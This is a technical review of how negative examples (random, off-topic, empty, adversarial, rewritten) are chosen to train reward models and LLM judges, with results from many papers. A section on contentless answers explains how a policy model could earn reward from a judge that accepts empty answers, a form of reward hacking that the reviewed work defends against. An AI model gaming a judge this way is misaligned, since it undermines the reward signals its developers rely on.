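The theory behind hard negatives comes from contrastive learning, in which a model learns to place related items close together. An encoder f turns each item into a vector. Training raises the similarity f(x)·f(x⁺) between an item x (the *anchor*) and a related item x⁺, relative to the similarities between x and several negatives. Each negative is pushed away from the anchor in proportion to e raised to the power of its similarity, so a negative whose similarity is 6 lower than another's gets about a four-hundredth of the push.

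*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* uses this to choose negatives. It draws each candidate x⁻ with a probability proportional to p(x⁻) · e^(β f(x)·f(x⁻)), where x is the anchor, f is the encoder, p(x⁻) is how common the candidate is, and β sets the difficulty. At β = 0 this is ordinary random sampling, and at high β nearly all the negatives are close to the anchor. The paper proves that if the negatives are as hard as possible and never belong to the anchor's class, the best encoder maps each class to a single point and spreads the classes as far apart as it can. On one set of images, hard sampling needed 60 passes through the data to match 400 passes of ordinary sampling.

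Raising β further did not always help. The method can only estimate which candidates share the anchor's class, and candidates close to the anchor often do. When the researchers used true labels to improve this estimate, accuracy kept rising with β until it levelled off, which suggests that the earlier problem came from treating same-class candidates as negatives. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) avoids this by using labels to exclude those candidates.

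Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, make a related argument about search, where a model has to find the right document for a query. They show that training converges fastest if it samples each negative in proportion to the size of its gradient. Most random documents have almost no loss, and therefore almost no gradient. If D documents out of C are hard to tell from the right one, the probability that a random batch of b documents contains a hard one is at most bD/C. With 100 hard documents in a million and a batch of eight, that is 0.08%. (The paper divides by C twice, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion stands.) In their measurements, the random negatives included none of the 100 documents that the model scored highest, and the gradients were close to zero. Negatives taken from the model's top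 results had gradients orders of magnitude larger.

Several of these assumptions fail for judges. The theorem about classes assumes a fixed set of classes, with every item belonging to one. Answers don't fall into such classes, because "212 °F" is right for one question and wrong for a similar one, and because quality comes in degrees. The argument about batches assumes random draws from a huge collection, so it applies to unrelated answers but not to negatives that a developer writes for a particular question.

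In contrastive learning, a negative gets a stronger push when it is close to the anchor, but in a Bradley–Terry reward model, a rejected answer gets a weaker update when it is close to the chosen one, for the reason Xie and colleagues give. A developer who selects negatives by similarity may therefore pick pairs that produce weak updates under the standard loss.

Finally, a large gradient doesn't guarantee that the model learns something useful. A mislabelled negative also produces a large gradient, so *SimANS* (2022), also about search, favours negatives ranked near the right document over those at the very top of the list. Even with perfect labels, the size of a gradient only indicates how fast the training loss can fall, and even the temperature checker has a very low training loss.

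### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what ranking a Bradley–Terry model ends up with. If the chosen and rejected answers to a question x come independently from two sources, the ideal score of an answer y is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the source of chosen answers and the source of rejected answers produce y. If every chosen answer is "100 °C" and every rejected one is about France, "90 °C" has a probability of zero in both. The ratio is 0/0, so the data leave its score undetermined.

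The formula also shows a drawback of minimal edits. An edited answer is not independent of the original, so Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit the data poorly.

In one analysis of learning from a limited number of pairs, two quantities govern accuracy. One is the *margin*, the true difference in score between two answers. A wide margin helps because a model can misjudge the difference by a lot and still get the order right. The other is *connectivity*, written λ, which measures how well the training pairs pin down the scores needed in the test. For any two scorers the model could learn, the average squared difference between their score gaps on the training pairs is divided by how much their disagreement varies across the test answers. The smallest such ratio is λ. For any threshold k, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of test pairs with a margin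 of k or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k²λ).

The temperature checker and the real judge have the same gap on every unrelated pair but disagree about "90 °C". The ratio for these two scorers is zero, so λ is zero and the guarantee is vacuous, however wide the margins in the training data are.

Using only the hardest negatives is not best either. In a small simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the negatives from very low-scoring to very high-scoring. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was low, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

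They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real preference data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. The models trained on two safety-focused sets had wide margins but low connectivity, and scored 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on SHP had narrower margins and much higher connectivity, and scored 78.4%. The model trained on UltraFeedback had the widest margins and the second-highest connectivity, and scored 82.2%, but it had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. Four data sets are also too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity.

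## What happened when earlier systems were trained on random wrong answers?

Researchers in dialogue evaluation, document search and multiple-choice testing encountered easy negatives before anyone used large language models as judges. They relied on these negatives for the same reason, which is that a wrong answer picked at random is easy to produce and needs no label.

### Chatbot replies

A conversation can continue in many good ways, so comparing a chatbot's reply word for word with one reference reply works badly. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, instead trained a small network to score how well a reply r fits the message q before it. They had about 1.4 million real exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum, and no human ratings. For each real exchange, they drew another reply r⁻ at random from the training set and minimized

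max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻)),

where s is the network's score and Δ is a fixed margin. Once the real reply leads by Δ, the loss is exactly zero and the pair has nothing more to teach.

This worked well by the standards of the time. Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots, and the network's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.43 for one chatbot and 0.41 for the other. The best word-overlap measure reached 0.28 and 0.17, while the volunteers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.49 and 0.47 on average. Chatbots in 2017 presumably went off topic a lot, so a relevance detector would have been most of what a developer needed.

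Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, tested such metrics on irrelevant replies that look relevant. Their data set, DailyDialog++, has 19,071 short conversations with five good replies each. For 11,429 of them, people also wrote five adversarial replies, which reuse or echo words from the conversation but make no sense as replies. In one conversation, one speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute and the other doubts it. A good reply is "Start your timer, here we go," while an adversarial one is "Push up the window and look out for a minute."

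Sai and colleagues tested each metric on five good replies and five bad ones per conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The first number in each cell of the table is the accuracy when the bad replies were random, and the second is the accuracy when they were adversarial. BERT+DNN is a small network on top of BERT, an early pretrained language model. DEB is their own metric, a version of BERT trained further on Reddit conversations.

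| Metric | Trained on random negatives | Trained on adversarial negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 78.2 / 65.0 | 70.8 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 83.9 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 / 68.9 | 64.0 / 90.5 | 79.9 / 86.5 |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 / 60.1 | 60.5 / 87.7 | 73.9 / 86.6 |
| DEB | 88.3 / 66.8 | 86.2 / 82.0 | 88.7 / 92.7 |

DEB's 66.8% is misleadingly high because DEB accepted most of the good replies. After training on random negatives, it rejected only 45.6% of the adversarial ones.

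Training on a very large number of random negatives did little to improve accuracy on adversarial replies. The Reddit training used 654 million real exchanges and as many random replies. It raised BERT's accuracy by 11.5 points when the bad replies were random, but by only 1.7 points when they were adversarial. Adding the adversarial replies from 100 conversations, about 500 replies, raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%.

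Training on adversarial replies alone caused a different failure. RUBER-Large, which had previously handled random replies well, dropped to 64.0% on them. Sai and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their data contain two possible shortcuts. The adversarial replies average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the good ones, and they were designed to borrow from the conversation. A scorer that gave low scores to long replies or to words from the conversation would do well on the adversarial test and badly on the random one. Training on both kinds of negative reversed most of the drop.

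Scores on the random test were also a poor guide to how well a metric would agree with people. Sai and colleagues had people rate replies from five chatbots and compared the ratings with the scores of metrics trained on random negatives. BERT+DNN, which had scored 74.7% on the random test, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the ratings. RUBER had scored only a few points higher on the random test and reached 0.11. DEB reached 0.44, so a metric trained without adversarial replies could still be useful.

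### Making the hard replies automatically

Having people write adversarial replies is slow and costs money. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) used language models to write them in two ways.

One method blanks out parts of a relevant sentence and has a model fill the blanks as if the sentence belonged to a different conversation. For example, a guest asked about a hotel stay replies that they enjoyed the marriage. Because a filled blank can still produce a good reply, Gupta and colleagues banned the original words and made closely related words a hundred times less likely. The other method gives a model a wrong conversation and a few keywords from the right one, or words related to them. The resulting reply mentions the right things but responds to the wrong conversation.

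They then trained scorers built on BERT. Every training set contained random negatives, and the table shows what else they added to each. The last column gives each scorer's correlation with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of chatbot replies.

| Added negatives | Accuracy, adversarial test | Accuracy, random test | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 77.8 | 89.3 | 0.30 |
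| Good replies with words swapped by rule | 77.2 | 88.6 | 0.32 |
| Replies found by keyword search | 84.4 | 87.7 | 0.31 |
| Filled blanks | 87.5 | 88.3 | 0.34 |
| Replies written from keywords | 87.0 | 89.3 | 0.38 |
| Human-written (DailyDialog++) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 0.35 |

On the adversarial test, the two automatic methods achieved about 70% of the gain from human-written negatives. That test favored the human-written negatives because its replies came from the same data set. On the ratings, the keyword method did better than the human-written negatives.

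Training on rule-based swaps, which changed names, pronouns and numbers or inserted a "not", brought no gain on the adversarial test. But the resulting model's scores correlated with the ratings slightly better than those of the model trained on keyword-search negatives, which had gained almost seven points on that test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the swaps resemble the errors of real chatbots, which contradict themselves and get facts wrong. People asked to write an irrelevant reply produce a different kind of wrong answer. A developer who chose negatives by the adversarial test alone would have rejected the swaps.

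In *PoE*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) later combined random and generated negatives in a training set of two million pairs. They warned that random replies are mostly too simple as negatives and are occasionally good replies. To remove mislabelled pairs, they ran DEB on the whole set and kept only the pairs it labelled with at least 90% confidence. Like the Self-Taught Evaluator's filter, this must also have removed many of the pairs that were hardest for the filtering model.

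### Document search

A search system that answers questions has to find a passage containing the answer among millions of others. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues built one in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). It searches 21 million Wikipedia passages, and they trained it on about 59,000 questions, each paired with a passage known to be right. Most of the negatives, the wrong passages used in training, took no extra work to find, because the right passage for one question could serve as a wrong passage for all the other questions in its training batch.

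They measured how often at least one of the system's top five passages contained the answer. The figure was 52.1% with 31 easy negatives per question and 55.8% with 127. They then added one harder passage per question, which shared many words with the question but lacked the answer. BM25, an older keyword-matching method, supplied these passages, and each one served as a negative for every question in the batch. The figure rose to 65.0% with 31 easy negatives and 65.8% with 127. Adding one hard negative per question therefore improved the results far more than quadrupling the easy ones, and adding a second gave no further improvement.

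In a simpler setup with seven negatives per question, replacing random negatives with hard ones (BM25 passages) raised the top-five score from 47.0% to 50.0% but lowered the top-hundred score from 77.8% to 74.8%. So the system got better at fine distinctions and worse at rough ones, much like RUBER-Large.

Xiong and colleagues took negatives from the search model's own latest top results. They tested this method on MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into Bing. A system gets 1 point if the first right passage is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on down to tenth place. The average score was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with negatives from BM25, a keyword matcher, 0.311 with a mixture of the two, and 0.330 with the model's own top results. Only 15% of the BM25 negatives were among the wrong passages that the trained model ranked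 highest. The rest were hard for a keyword matcher but fairly easy for the model in training.

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, tried a similar method on the same collection and got a shock.

| Training negatives | Average score on MS MARCO |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 |
| Top results, unfiltered | 0.260 |
| Top results, filtered | 0.364 |

The hard negatives made the system much worse, because many of them were right answers that annotators hadn't marked. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, and its annotators marked an average of 1.1 as right for each question. Qu and colleagues read the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were right or highly relevant. For the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the second result showed that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz. That is enough to work out the answer, but the passage counted as wrong in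 the training data.

Random negatives have much less of this problem. When Sai and colleagues had people check 500 of their random replies, 95% really were irrelevant.

RocketQA's filter is a slower model that is more accurate than the search model because it reads the question and passage together instead of encoding them separately. A top-ranked passage became a negative only if the slower model scored it below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Karpukhin and colleagues used a filter that needed less computation, excluding any passage that contained the answer. This works for names and dates but not for answers that are explanations.

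It is still unclear why Xiong and colleagues did well with unfiltered negatives from the same collection. Mislabelled negatives may have had less influence on their system because they drew only one negative per right passage from the top 200 results, while Qu and colleagues used four. The two systems also differed in other ways, and neither paper isolates the cause.

### Multiple-choice questions

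In a multiple-choice test, the negatives are the wrong options. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a test of common sense with 113,000 questions. Each question describes a scene from a video and offers four continuations. One is real, and a language model wrote the other three.

Style can reveal that a text is machine-written, so Zellers and colleagues used *adversarial filtering*. They generated many wrong endings for each question, trained classifiers to distinguish them from the real ending, replaced the ones the classifiers identified, and repeated this with newly trained classifiers. People scored 88% on the resulting test. The best model the researchers tried scored 59%, but BERT scored 86% about two months later.

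In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT had scored so well on the earlier test. When they hid the scene and showed BERT only the four endings, its accuracy dropped from 87% to 75%, where guessing would score 25%. BERT could therefore answer most questions without the scene, using traces in the endings that the older classifiers had missed. For the new test, they used a better model to write the wrong endings and BERT itself to filter them. People scored about 96% on this test, and BERT scored 47%.

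The obvious objection is that this test measures how much a model differs from BERT. If the filter keeps the wrong endings that fool BERT, the test is harder for BERT and models like it than for models that make different mistakes. HellaSwag's first results don't fit the extreme version of this objection, since BERT still scored higher than every other model in the paper.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that filtering a test against a model can make comparisons between models unfair. Filtering existing tests against 18 different models made the tests harder, but the ranking of the models could change with the choice of filter. In smaller experiments on tests that people had written to fool a particular model, that model did disproportionately badly. Filtering also favoured questions on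 which human annotators disagreed, which are the most likely to have a wrong label. To interpret a judge's score on a filtered benchmark such as LLMBar, readers need to know which model was used to filter it.

A filtered test also gets old. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, about as well as people.

### What carries over to large judges

RUBER's network had to learn what a relevant reply looks like and could do so from random replies, but a large pretrained judge can already recognize one. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models on the DailyDialog++ replies without training them for the task. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the adversarial replies, more than twice the share DEB rejected after training on random replies. The data set had been public for years, so GPT-4 might have seen some of it, but GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 also each rejected more than 90%.

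The errors were now on the good replies, of which GPT-4 accepted only 80.4% and GPT-3.5 only 59.4%. Zhao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 66 million parameters, on good and adversarial replies. It accepted 91.8% of the good replies and rejected 90.3% of the adversarial ones, which put it slightly ahead of GPT-4 overall. If a judge's main fault is rejecting good but unexpected replies, it needs to see a wider range of good replies, and showing it more irrelevant ones is unlikely to help.

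A judge that rejects word-reuse tricks can still miss mistakes that are more natural. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, someone asks about a weekend in Paris and the reply praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. A language model working alone gave this reply 4.3 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.5 it gave a reply about the Eiffel Tower. This is one example, chosen to show off their combined method, but a topic check lets through this kind of near miss.

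Training only on hard negatives may harm large judges less. In DailyDialog++, switching from random to adversarial training lowered RUBER-Large's score on the random test by 18 points, but lowered the score of DEB, which had far more pretraining, by only two. But pretraining didn't stop DEB from mistaking adversarial replies for good ones before the switch. A developer who adds a new scoring layer to a pretrained model and trains it on unrelated answers could therefore still end up with something like the temperature checker.

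RocketQA's 70% figure is specific to search, where nobody had looked at most of the passages. Negatives for judges usually come from a procedure meant to produce a worse answer, so fewer of them should be mislabelled, though the risk still grows as the negatives get harder. RocketQA's remedy, filtering, may not carry over to judges. Qu and colleagues could filter their negatives with a slower model that was more accurate than the one they were training. A developer training the most accurate judge available has no better judge to do the filtering, and has to rely on human labels, answers that a program can check, or the judge's own verdicts.

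## When do irrelevant or empty answers help a judge?

Irrelevant and empty answers help when a judge fails to reject them. Some reward models barely use the question, and training on off-topic negatives makes them use it. Some judges accept answers with no content, and training on a modest number of contentless negatives mostly fixes this. There is much less evidence that either kind of negative teaches a judge to distinguish a correct answer from a similar wrong one, such as "100 °C" from "90 °C".

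### Reward models that ignore the question

In ordinary preference data, both answers in a pair respond to the same question. A reward model can then do well without using the question, as long as something in the answers predicts which one the rater chose. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives length as an example. If 80% of the chosen answers are longer, a model can get 80% of the pairs right by counting tokens. In the paper's own training data, about 700,000 pairs from eight public collections, the chosen answer was longer around 60% of the time.

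Their robust reward model (RRM) also trains on answers to other questions. For each question, they draw two other examples at random and add the four answers from those examples to the question's own two, which makes six candidate answers and 15 pairs.

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own two answers | 1 | The rater's choice |
| One of its own answers and a borrowed one | 8 | Its own answer wins |
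| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

Before any filtering, every answer wins four comparisons with borrowed answers under its own question and loses four under the two questions that borrow it. For example, "100 °C" beats an answer about Paris when the question is about water, and loses to one when the question is about France. An answer's length, bold type and stock opening phrases are the same whether it wins or loses, so no feature of the answer alone can predict these labels. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't have to list the shortcuts they wanted to remove.

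The method creates 14 new pairs for every original one, and Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy to teach the model anything. They trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs, ran it on a random half of the new ones, and kept only those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labelled 0.5. An off-topic negative that any human reader could easily reject therefore survived only if the ordinary model gave it at least a 20% chance of winning. Their totals imply that about a third of the checked pairs survived. Many of these may have been ties, since a model trained without ties will usually favor one answer.

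### The causal argument

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a causal graph. The question X and the two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, determine S, which is how much better one answer meets the question than the other. The answers alone determine the *artifact* A, such as a difference in length or formatting. S influences the label C. The graph leaves open whether A also influences C directly.

We can't always tell from ordinary data whether a model judges answers by quality or by length. Suppose the probability that the first answer wins is σ(β_s S + β_a A), where S is how much better it is than the second and A is how much longer. If better answers were always longer in exact proportion, so that A = S, this probability would be σ((β_s + β_a)S), which depends only on the sum of the two weights for any given S. A model that uses only quality (β_s = 1, β_a = 0) would then fit the data exactly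 as well as one that uses only length (β_s = 0, β_a = 1).

If no arrow runs from A to C, two independence conditions hold:

- A ⊥ C | (Y₁, Y₂): once we know the two answers, the artifact carries no further information about the label.
- A ⊥ C | S: once we know the difference in quality, the artifact carries no further information about the label.

Some added pairs keep the answers but change the question, which can change the label while the artifact stays the same. Others keep an on-topic winner and swap the off-topic loser for another, which changes the artifact while the label stays the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a reward model trains on the original and added pairs together, the causal graph has no arrow from the artifact (A) to the label (C).

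This conclusion is too strong. The difference in length between two given answers is fixed, so for length the condition on (Y₁, Y₂) holds trivially, whatever raters like. The condition on S is more useful, but the added pairs only compare an on-topic answer with an off-topic one, where the difference in quality is enormous, or two off-topic answers, where there is none. None of them compares two on-topic answers, which is what a reward model normally has to do.

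A scorer can fit the added pairs and still give longer on-topic answers higher scores. Let T be 1 if an answer fits the question and 0 if it doesn't, let L be its length, and let the score be aT + cL + dTL. The scores of two off-topic answers differ by c times their difference in length, so the ties push c towards zero. A large a puts on-topic answers above off-topic ones. But the added pairs don't push d towards zero, and the original pairs favour a positive d, which raises the scores of longer on-topic answers.

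Real networks don't seem to exploit the gap fully. Liu and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding the same opening phrase to 10% of the chosen answers, then trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. When each model had to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase, RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. So the augmentation weakens shortcuts but isn't guaranteed to remove them.

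The method also assumes that only an answer's fit to the question matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety is an exception. In half of the pairs where an on-topic answer beats a borrowed one, the winner is the answer that the rater rejected, possibly because it was harmful. Two borrowed answers count as a tie even if only one is harmful.

### What changed on the tests

Liu and colleagues trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open-weight model. RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%, but the gain was uneven, and other researchers found a different pattern when they later re-ran the comparison. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained RRM on a smaller collection of about 60,000 pairs. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*,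 used 70,000 pairs from the original collection. Both teams were comparing RRM with their own methods.

| Reward model | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2 billion | 42.5 → 49.0 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 72.3 → 70.1 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9 billion, compares two answers | 63.6 → 71.1 | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
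| Srivastava and colleagues, 9 billion, scores each answer | 58.9 → 69.2 | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9 billion | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2 billion | 54.8 → 57.2 | 83.2 → 68.9 | 66.2 → 79.5 |

The only consistent improvement is on hard chat questions, where scores rise by 2 to 14 points in all six rows and in four other settings Srivastava and colleagues tried. Most of these questions come from LLMBar, which includes polished answers to slightly different instructions. These answers get high scores from a reward model that ignores the instruction. Training on off-topic negatives penalizes the same mistake in more obvious cases, and this evidently helps with some near misses too. This is the best evidence that easy negatives can improve performance on hard ones, but it only covers hard negatives that also fail to match the request.

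On reasoning questions, RRM did worse than the ordinary model in the original study. It did better in both of Lu and colleagues' settings and in five of Srivastava and colleagues' six. Liu and colleagues guess that shortcuts of this kind affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why RRM didn't do better in the original study, but not why it did worse.

The safety results are the most worrying, with a drop of 14 points in one re-run. Lu and colleagues weren't testing exactly the same method, because their reward model scores answers one at a time and they had to change how RRM handles ties. They also noticed a problem with their own method, which favours answers that reflect the question's intent. A refusal can look off topic next to an answer that complies with a harmful request. Training on off-topic negatives may well teach a reward model the same mistake.

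### Shorter answers from the trained chatbots

Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a chatbot. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and further training made the best answer more likely relative to the worst. On AlpacaEval-2, which compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. This measure adjusts for the evaluator's preference for longer answers.

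The plain win rate rose much less, from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The RRM chatbot therefore did slightly better than the other chatbot while writing answers 29% shorter, which is a real improvement but a different one from what a 19-point gain suggests.

Correcting for length alone achieved much of the improvement. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, produced a chatbot with a length-controlled win rate of 48.29% and an MT-Bench score of 8.39, slightly above the RRM chatbot's 8.31. The RRM chatbot's win rate without length control was six points higher than ODIN's, so RRM probably corrected something besides length.

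Nearly all of the benefit came from the off-topic negatives. When Liu and colleagues left out the ties, the length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point, to 51.73%, and the answers were one character shorter on average. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44. They didn't test the ties without the off-topic negatives, so the ties might still help on their own.

### Ties that clean up after harder examples

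Srivastava and colleagues found more use for ties in their own method, Crome. It starts by having a language model list five qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to change just one of them. The model improves answers that raters rejected and degrades answers that they chose. Crome then pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version as chosen.

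These pairs are harder than off-topic ones, but a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, for instance, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, places them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

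−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The slope of the tie loss is σ(Δ) − ½, where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is zero when the scores are equal, and when they differ, training pulls them together. A clear explanation of boiling and a confusing one are equally useless as answers to a question about France, so any remaining difference in score comes from something other than their fit to the question. Training on ties therefore discourages the reward model from using whatever the rewriting changed by accident, even if nobody has identified it. This argument has the same gap as RRM's, because the model could ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in on-topic ones.

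Srivastava and colleagues filtered the new pairs with the same 0.2 threshold as RRM and ended up with about 3.5 times as much data as they started with. They then compared several kinds of tie:

- No ties, only the targeted changes. This did worst.
- A paraphrase tied with its original.
- The worse answer, rewritten to match the better one's content but keep its own style, tied with the better one. This did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's choices survive harmless changes such as paraphrasing or added quotation marks.
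- Two answers tied under an unrelated question. This did best on RewardBench overall and on its hard chat questions.

Pairing existing answers with an unrelated question is practical because nobody has to rewrite anything. A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, but two answers about boiling water are certain to be useless for a question about France.

It's unclear why ties mattered in Crome when they hardly mattered in RRM. One likely reason is that RRM already has off-topic negatives, which balance the same features of the answers, and Crome has none. Crome's rewrites also leave their own traces in the answers, so there is more for the ties to correct.

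Crome scored higher than RRM on safety and reasoning in all six settings that Srivastava and colleagues tried. In the main setting, where the 9-billion-parameter model compares two answers, Crome scored 87.1 on safety against RRM's 74.7, and 94.4 on reasoning against 87.3. On hard chat questions, however, RRM scored higher in three of the six settings. Borrowed answers, which take no model calls to produce, worked about as well as a large set of targeted rewrites for catching answers to the wrong instruction. Crome's advantage was in qualities that have little to do with relevance, and Srivastava and colleagues describe contrasts with off-topic answers as giving only a baseline understanding of relevance.

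Most of this would not have shown up on ordinary test data. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the ordinary model scored 74.6%, RRM 75.2% and Crome 74.0%. On reWordBench, they scored 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7%. Held-out pairs contain the same shortcuts as the training pairs, so relying on those shortcuts doesn't lower a model's score on them. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs would probably conclude that easy negatives weren't worth adding.

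### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that even capable judges sometimes accept answers with no content. This matters most when the judge's verdicts are used as the reward for training another model. If the judge accepts such answers 10% of the time, a model that can solve only 5% of the problems gets more reward by giving them than by attempting the problems.

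Zhao and colleagues studied judges that are given a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response is correct. An earlier project had trained such a judge from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 160,000 ordinary examples. Zhao's team sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a new worked solution for each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically announces a plan without solving anything. They labelled these truncated answers as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples and trained the same base model on the combined set. None of the empty answers used in their test were in the added data.

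| Training of the 7-billion-parameter judge | False acceptance, average | False acceptance, worst case | Agreement with human labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The ordinary examples had already removed most false acceptances on average. Adding truncated answers brought the rate close to zero and mainly improved the worst case, which is the most successful contentless answer on the most vulnerable set of questions. The worst case matters more than the average in training, because a model rewarded for such an answer will keep using it.

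Adding 20,000 examples with the same label did not appear to make the judge too likely to reject answers. Its agreement with human labels on 500 answers barely changed, with kappa going from 0.91 to 0.90. Results on two public tests of this kind of judge were mixed. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on the standard test and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder one. The truncated answers therefore reduced false acceptances without clearly improving or harming the judge's other results. A larger version with 32 billion parameters was a little less reliable, with a false acceptance rate of 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst, and a kappa of 0.87.

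### Irrelevant answers on their own

In RRM, off-topic negatives supplemented hundreds of thousands of human-labelled pairs of on-topic answers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a scorer without such pairs. It learned to rank captions for an image, with human captions from the web as the chosen ones. The scorer was a single layer of a few thousand weights on top of a vision-language model that they left unchanged.

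When the only negatives were captions of other images, the scorer reached 99% accuracy in training. On Multimodal RewardBench, a test of preferences between answers about images, it did worse than the underlying model had done without this training. It also became more sensitive to length and style, even though RRM uses off-topic answers to reduce that sensitivity.

Li and colleagues explain the failure with the same kind of ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived for Bradley–Terry models. If the negatives are random captions, the ideal score for a caption y of an image x is, up to a scale and a constant,

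log( p(y | x) / p(y) ),

which measures how much more likely the caption is for this image than for images in general. An image of two horses beside a red fence makes any caption about horses and fences much more likely, including one that calls the fence blue. An accurate and an inaccurate caption on the same topic can therefore get the same score.

They had far more success with small changes to the original caption, such as turning the red fence blue. Their final recipe relies mainly on such edits and takes only 15% of its negatives from other images. The recipe raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 52.5% to 68.0%.

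A single layer on a fixed model can learn only a little, so a fully trained judge might benefit more from irrelevant answers. Li and colleagues also mention earlier work that trained a reward model for text without labels, using the real continuation of a web page as the chosen text and continuations of other pages as negatives. So irrelevant negatives alone can sometimes be enough to train a usable scorer.

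## Do harder negatives train better judges?

Harder negatives probably help, but the evidence is weaker than the reported gains suggest. Three recent methods train judges on near misses, with clear reported improvements. All three also changed something else, usually the number of training pairs, and none was tested with easy negatives in place of its hard ones. In one experiment that kept the number of pairs fixed, harder negatives made almost no difference.

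### Answers rewritten to flip the label

A judge that scores one answer at a time usually learns from single labelled answers to many questions. These answers differ in topic, length and style as well as in their labels, so the judge can't easily learn which difference decided the label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* introduces a method called CPA, which adds training pairs where both answers respond to the same question.

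1. CPA starts with a labelled answer, such as "90 °C", marked incorrect.
2. One model (DeepSeek-V3.2) writes a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label, such as "100 °C".
3. Another model (DeepSeek-R1) compares the two answers in both orders. If either verdict conflicts with the original label, the first model tries again, and after a fixed number of failures CPA gives up on that answer.
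4. The judge trains on the single answers and the accepted pairs together. In use, it sees only single answers.

The paper trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, separately on six yes-or-no criteria. The scores are macro-F1, which weights performance on the two labels equally.

| Criterion | Single answers only | With CPA's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 89.4 | 91.3 |
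| No harmful content | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| No invented facts | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Faithful tool parameters | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Correct | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 90.4 |

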